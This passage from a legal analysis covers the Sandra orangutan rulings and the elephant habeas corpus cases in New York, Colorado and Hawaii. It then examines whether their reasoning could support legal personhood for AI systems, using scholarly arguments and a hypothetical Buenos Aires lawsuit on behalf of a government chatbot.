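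The constitutional lawyer Daniel Sabsay gives the best practical reason for granting animals rights. He argues that if animals are property, a court can consider their welfare only when some human has a personal interest to defend. The 2016 appeal ruling weakens this argument in Buenos Aires because it let any inhabitant sue over Sandra's living conditions through a collective right. The argument is still serious in places without such a rule.

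The legal theorist Ricardo Guibourg, whom Muñiz quotes, thinks it would be enough to prohibit mistreatment and decide where the apes should go. The dog and puma cases support him, because the judges could have issued the same practical orders without declaring anyone a subject of rights. In Cecilia's case, however, Mauricio had to recognize Cecilia as having a right to liberty before granting habeas corpus, because the writ protects somebody's liberty.

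### Courts abroad

Courts outside Argentina have mostly faced this harder question, and the claimants have usually lost. In 2022, Chilean courts refused a petition for another orangutan, Sandai. That June, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, voted five to two to deny habeas corpus to Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo.

In Happy's case, *Nonhuman Rights Project v. Breheny*, the majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and that extending it to elephants would unsettle the law on farming, pets and research. Judges Rowan Wilson and Jenny Rivera dissented. Wilson argued that courts had used the writ for enslaved people and others to whom the law denied full rights, so the lack of an existing right could not settle the matter. Rivera stressed Happy's autonomy and thought her captivity unjust in itself. The judges disagreed about the history and purpose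 of habeas corpus in English and American law, and an Argentine dictum on animal cruelty had little bearing on that question.

The same organisation is now before the Hawaii Supreme Court on behalf of Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. It filed the petition in 2023, and a circuit court dismissed it in 2024. Three judges of the Hawaii Intermediate Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal on 28 January in their *Summary Disposition Order* (2026). They held that elephants are not "persons" in the ordinary sense of the habeas corpus statute, that the statute replaces the older common law writ, and that this writ also covered only persons.

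The order does not mention Sandra or any other foreign case. It cites the organisation's defeats in New York, Colorado, Michigan and Connecticut. Its argument from the meaning of "person" resembles the one the Argentine appeal chamber gave in November 2014, when it refused habeas corpus for Sandra. The judges who issued the order also found habeas corpus unsuitable because the petition sought only a move from one form of confinement to another. The same objection would apply to Sandra and Cecilia, who both went to sanctuaries where they still live in enclosures.

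Two of the three judges wrote separately that the organisation should take its case to the legislature. For the purposes of the appeal, they did not dispute that elephants are intelligent and deserve proper care. Like Muñiz, they saw Hawaii's cruelty laws as evidence that legislators can protect animals while keeping them legally distinct from humans.

The Hawaii Supreme Court's *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) allowed a further appeal. Eugene Fahey, a retired judge of the New York Court of Appeals, supported the elephants in October. His *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026) lists only American court decisions as authorities, although a successful foreign case would have been an obvious one to cite if he had thought it helpful.

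The justices heard the case on 9 November 2026. The organisation's lawyer, Jake Davis, asked them to declare the elephants eligible for a hearing on whether they can go free (Angarone, 2026, *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*). He based this on the elephants' autonomy, while the Argentine judges in Sandra's case had started from cruelty and suffering. The city's lawyer, Patricia Sendao, called the request "a sweeping pronouncement" that would fundamentally alter animal welfare law (blooloop, 2026, *Honolulu Zoo elephants seek legal right to "liberty" in Hawaii Supreme Court*).

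The Hawaii justices had not announced a decision in the case of the elephants Mari and Vaigai by early December 2026. An order to release them would apply only to those two. But if the justices held that elephants can use habeas corpus, and needed that holding to decide the case, Hawaii's lower courts would have to follow it for other elephants. No court gave Sandra a ruling that bound other courts in this way. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Should animals have human rights* (2026) understates the effect of such a holding when it suggests that a ruling would probably apply only to Mari and Vaigai.

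## How do writers on AI use the case, and does its reasoning reach AI?

Writers on AI cite Sandra's case less often than its fame would suggest. A political scientist has used it in arguments about AI, as has one of the orangutan specialists who gave evidence to Judge Liberatori. Other writers on AI personhood tend to cite unsuccessful American lawsuits on behalf of chimpanzees and elephants.

### The authors who name Sandra

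Among writers on AI, Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, discusses the case at greatest length. In *Rights for Robots* (2021), he examines five animal cases, including the 2014 and 2015 rulings on Sandra, to see whether their reasoning could support rights for robots. He correctly treats the famous sentence in the 2014 ruling as a dictum. He concludes that the two rulings offer "uneven support for extending rights to intelligent machines".

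Gellers objects to the order of reasoning in the 2014 ruling. He thinks one should first establish what kind of person an entity is, then its legal status, and only then its rights. The cassation judges instead asserted that animals have rights and inferred that animals are subjects of rights, without explaining where the rights came from. A lawyer could replace "animal" with "robot" in their sentence, but that would only assert that robots have rights, without giving a reason.

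Gellers finds the 2015 ruling more useful. In it, Judge Liberatori treated legal categories as human inventions that change with society, and she looked to French law for a new one. A judge willing to do both might one day include a machine in a new legal category. But Gellers writes that the value of this flexibility for anything other than an animal "remains unclear".

He follows Sandra's story as far as her move to Florida but omits the appeal of June 2016. His table of cases lists the outcome of the second case as Sandra's recognition as a legal subject, although an appeal court had struck out that declaration years before his book appeared. The mistake does little to weaken his conclusion, because he doubts anyway that animal rights will settle the question of robot rights, and he turns next to the rights of nature.

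Gary Shapiro relies on Sandra more directly. He is president of the Orang Utan Republik Foundation, has taught sign language to orangutans, and was one of the three foreign specialists in Liberatori's case. In his blog post *Minds Beyond the Mirror*, Shapiro (2025) proposes "graded personhood", a scale on which beings with greater capacities, such as sentience, autonomy and communication, earn more moral consideration. Wild orangutans would qualify now, and advanced AI systems might later. To show that this is not science fiction, he writes that Argentina recognised Sandra as a "nonhuman person".

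Shapiro does not mention the revocation, and he attributes one judge's reasoning to a whole country. The judge, Liberatori, said that Sandra had rights suited to the kind of animal she is, and did not use a scale. Shapiro's proposal needs its own defence, and he concedes that today's language models are not conscious "(yet)".

Journalists have discussed Sandra and AI together without drawing conclusions about one from the other. Pacific Standard's *The Battle for the Great Apes*, a long feature from 2016, is largely about Sandra and also covers the appeal. It mentions AI in one sentence, about legal scholars who expect a judge to decide someday whether a computer program is a person.

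### Arguments from other animal cases

Steven Wise, who corrected the early reports about Sandra, made the best-known link between ape lawsuits and AI. He told How We Get To Next, for its article *When Does an Artificial Intelligence Become a Person?*, that lawyers would make "the same arguments" for robots as for chimpanzees "when, and if, robots ever can attain consciousness". He was talking about his own organisation's cases, and the article does not mention Sandra. Wise limited his comparison to conscious robots and did not claim that success for a chimpanzee would help a machine that feels nothing.

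Writers who draw on such cases often begin by pointing out that legal persons need not be human. Michael Dorf, a law professor at Cornell, told How We Get To Next that sentience is neither necessary nor sufficient for personhood, since companies are persons and sentient animals are not. He added that rights and responsibilities can come "à la carte", as they do for infants. This is all right, but companies already show that legal persons need not be human, so the argument doesn't depend on the orangutan case. If a legislature made an AI system a legal person for convenience, as it does with companies, it wouldn't matter whether the system resembled an ape.

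A more ambitious claim is that judges can extend personhood without waiting for legislators. Liberatori's ruling is an attractive example because she worked from existing statutes, although the chimpanzee Cecilia's case is a better one. American judges have been much less willing to extend personhood. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court refused habeas corpus for five elephants and held that no nonhuman could use it "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated" it might be. Christopher Berry, who now runs the Nonhuman Rights Project, said in Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* that this sentence would "age and rot". He asked what would happen if people engineered a biological or synthetic species more complex than themselves.

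Berry has a point about the wording, because the Colorado judges ruled out beings they had no evidence about. But his objection also shows how little the animal cases have helped AI so far. In the dispute over a macaque's selfie, a federal appeal court held that animals cannot sue under a federal statute unless the statute mentions them. An AI system would probably face the same obstacle.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, refers to the chimpanzees Tommy and Kiko and the elephant Happy in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* (2025), but never mentions Sandra. He considers four possible grounds for personhood: membership of the human species, social contracts, communities and capacities. He rejects species membership because nobody needs a genetic test to know that they have a right to life. Each of the other grounds has a demanding version, which would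 exclude infants and some adults, and a weaker version, which might include insects and future AI systems.

Sebo then estimates how likely it is that insects and AI systems are persons, using numbers that he thinks are too sceptical. He gives the species view a one in four chance of being right, and each version of the other three views a one in eight chance. He supposes that insects and AI systems could qualify only on the three weaker versions, with a one in eight chance on each. The overall probability is then 3 × 1/8 × 1/8, or 3/64, roughly one in twenty. People already take precautions against much smaller risks, as the rules on drunk driving show. So if the law has only two categories, persons and nonpersons, Sebo thinks it should treat many insects and some future AI systems as persons with at least minimal rights.

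The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are assumed, and the same one-in-eight figure is used for two very different cases. Some insects respond to painkillers as humans do, and researchers cannot easily obtain that kind of evidence for software. The argument also depends heavily on there being only two categories. Sebo accepts that a middle category would be enough, and one of his own examples shows that lawmakers can take precautions without granting personhood. After a 2021 report found a realistic possibility of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives, the United Kingdom extended its animal sentience law to them without making them legal persons. The Buenos Aires appeal chamber likewise protected Sandra's welfare while declining to settle her legal status.

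### The case against the analogy

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he separates instrumental reasons for personhood, which concern convenience and accountability, from inherent reasons, which concern what an entity deserves.

Chesterman's instrumental argument is about who pays when an AI system causes harm. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they do. Chesterman replies that a manufacturer could then send an injured pedestrian to claim compensation from an electronic person that might own nothing. This is a strong objection to one kind of AI personhood, but it doesn't apply to Sandra's case, where nobody proposed to make her liable for anything.

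Animals are relevant to the inherent argument for AI personhood. Chesterman says that the law extended to more beings in the past because people came to see that they could suffer, whereas machines only "simulate response". He also warns of the "android fallacy", Neil Richards and William Smart's term for treating a machine that behaves socially as if it were a moral agent. Research supports part of this worry, since people readily attribute emotions to machines with eyes, voices or names.

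Chesterman is less convincing when he describes what would change his mind. A machine would have to experience the world, feel obligation and be able to explain why it acts. An orangutan or a baby would fail that test. Yet he reports the objection that American judges reasoned in a circle when they denied chimpanzees rights for having no duties, since infants have none either. Sentience alone would be a more consistent test. He also states flatly that machines do not suffer, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves. Sebo wants the law to take that uncertainty seriously.

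Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, object to a different part of the analogy. They distinguish two kinds of legal person. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, and the law can dissolve them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, already exist, and the law recognises them because of what they are. The paper calls this recognition "legal identity". It classes rivers with legal personality as fictional persons, because the law really creates an organisation of people with powers and duties concerning the river.

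Animals, they write, belong to neither group, because "the law universally considers animals to be objects". The Argentine ruling on Cecilia contradicts this, as does a 2019 Indian judgment, discussed by Gellers, that declared all animals in the state of Haryana legal entities with rights. But Sandra's case is not a good counterexample, because the only order that gave her a status was not upheld.

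The distinction is still useful, because Liberatori never made clear which kind of person she had in mind. She seemed to be creating a status when she wrote that all classification is a social construction, but recognising one when she relied on evidence that Sandra thinks and feels. A court could create such a status for an AI system without knowing anything about its inner life, but it would need evidence of that inner life to recognise the system as a person.

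Alexander and colleagues would continue to treat today's AI systems as objects, but they tentatively favour legal identity for some future ones that closely resemble humans. They argue that the law would otherwise become incoherent, for instance when people tried to marry companion robots or leave them money. They avoid relying on the claim that such systems would be sentient. By their reasoning, a robot could become a person while an orangutan remained a thing, so their argument for AI personhood does not depend on the Sandra ruling.

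### A hypothetical amparo for an AI system

This analysis uses a hypothetical case to test how far the Sandra rulings reach. In it, an association files an amparo in Buenos Aires on behalf of a chatbot that the city government owns and uses to answer residents' questions. The association claims that the chatbot is a non-human person, that constant use distresses it, and that the city's plan to delete it would violate its rights.

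Liberatori's main ground does not apply to AI, because Law 14.346, the cruelty statute, does not mention AI, and a judge cannot easily extend a criminal law to software. Zaffaroni's argument from hidden cruelty also fails for AI, because if somebody secretly wipes a chatbot, the obvious victim is its owner.

A change in the law might not save the argument. Chesterman suggests that legislators could one day ban the wanton destruction of social robots to protect human sensibilities, and compares this with cruelty statutes. If such a ban also covered robots destroyed in private, then on Zaffaroni's reasoning the protected interest would seem to belong to the robot, even if it felt nothing, which is hard to accept. His argument works for animals because people already agree that they can suffer, and the judge in the later Robledo case was right to state that premise openly.

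Liberatori's argument from the abuse of rights looks more promising, because it does not require the owned thing to have rights. But she had to identify a legal purpose that the city was defeating, and she found one in the cruelty law. The association would have to find another. It might show that deleting the chatbot would harm residents who depend on it, but it would then be protecting the residents, not the chatbot.

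The appeal to sentience raises two difficulties. Liberatori borrowed a French category that Gellers translates as *living* beings gifted with sentience, so a chatbot would have to be alive as well as sentient. The chatbot's sentience would also be the main point in dispute. In 2016 the appeal judges could leave Sandra's status aside because nobody disputed her sensitivity. The city would certainly dispute its chatbot's, and the judges could not avoid the question in the same way.

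Expert evidence would not easily settle the question for AI. Ferrari and Giudice could compare Sandra's behaviour with that of other orangutans, but a chatbot belongs to no species, and its normal behaviour is whatever its developers trained it to do. Its own statements would not help much either, because a system that has learned from human writing can say it is afraid whether or not it feels anything. In 2022 a Google engineer said that the company's LaMDA system, which had expressed a fear of being turned off, had become sentient, but, as Reason recounts, researchers dismissed the claim. People could also overlook an AI that does suffer. Max Daniel of the think tank Sentience Politics told How We Get To Next that the first digital beings able to suffer might resemble animals more than humans and be unable to tell anyone.

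The passage on social construction is the only part of the 2015 ruling that applies easily to AI. If people made the category of legal subject and have widened it before, they could widen it again to include machines, because the argument sets no biological limit. Elsewhere, Liberatori quoted an expert who described animals as self-maintaining organisms, which a chatbot is not. She did not make this a legal test, so it would not exclude AI by itself. The bigger weakness is that the argument from social construction would support personhood for a lamp post as much as for a chatbot, because it shows that the law can change but gives no reason for any particular change.

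The association would also have trouble getting into court. The 2016 judgment based AFADA's standing on a collective right concerning an endangered animal in a city-owned zoo, and the chatbot resembles that case only in being publicly owned. Residents could bring a collective claim about what the chatbot does to them, such as giving some groups worse advice, but they would not be suing on the chatbot's behalf.

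Even a sympathetic judge would face questions that an orangutan's rights could not settle, starting with who the claimant was. Sandra was one animal in one enclosure, which the court could order the city to improve. The city might run thousands of copies of its chatbot at once, and the association would have to say whether the rights belonged to the underlying model, to each copy or to each conversation. In How We Get To Next, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the related problem that a digital person free to reproduce could copy itself until it used up all available resources.

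The association's position would be much better if scientists came to agree that some AI systems can suffer and legislators then added those systems to the cruelty law. Liberatori's argument from the word "victim" would then apply to them almost unchanged, but it would still have the weakness that legal protection does not necessarily amount to a right.

### American laws that exclude animals and AI together

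Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out personhood for both AI and nonhuman animals. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's H.B. 249, the 2024 Utah Legal Personhood Amendments, also excludes plants, land and bodies of water. Alexander and colleagues cite the Utah law for its statement that AI systems are not persons.

These laws show that opponents of nonhuman personhood group animals with AI, as Wise and Shapiro do, but not that legislators found the two cases alike. A legislature can exclude both lakes and chatbots because neither is human, without forming any view about sentience. The laws also do not show that Sandra's case influenced anybody in Idaho or Utah. They fit better with a general wish to keep judges from creating new persons. Chesterman lists a similar measure among the options open to states and says it would prevent "judicial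 drift".

The laws deny personhood, but cruelty statutes can still protect animals in either state. These laws mainly weaken the claim that courts can act without the legislature. Liberatori could call Sandra a non-human person partly because she saw no legal obstacle. An Idaho judge who wanted to say the same of an ape or an AI system would first have to get around a statute.
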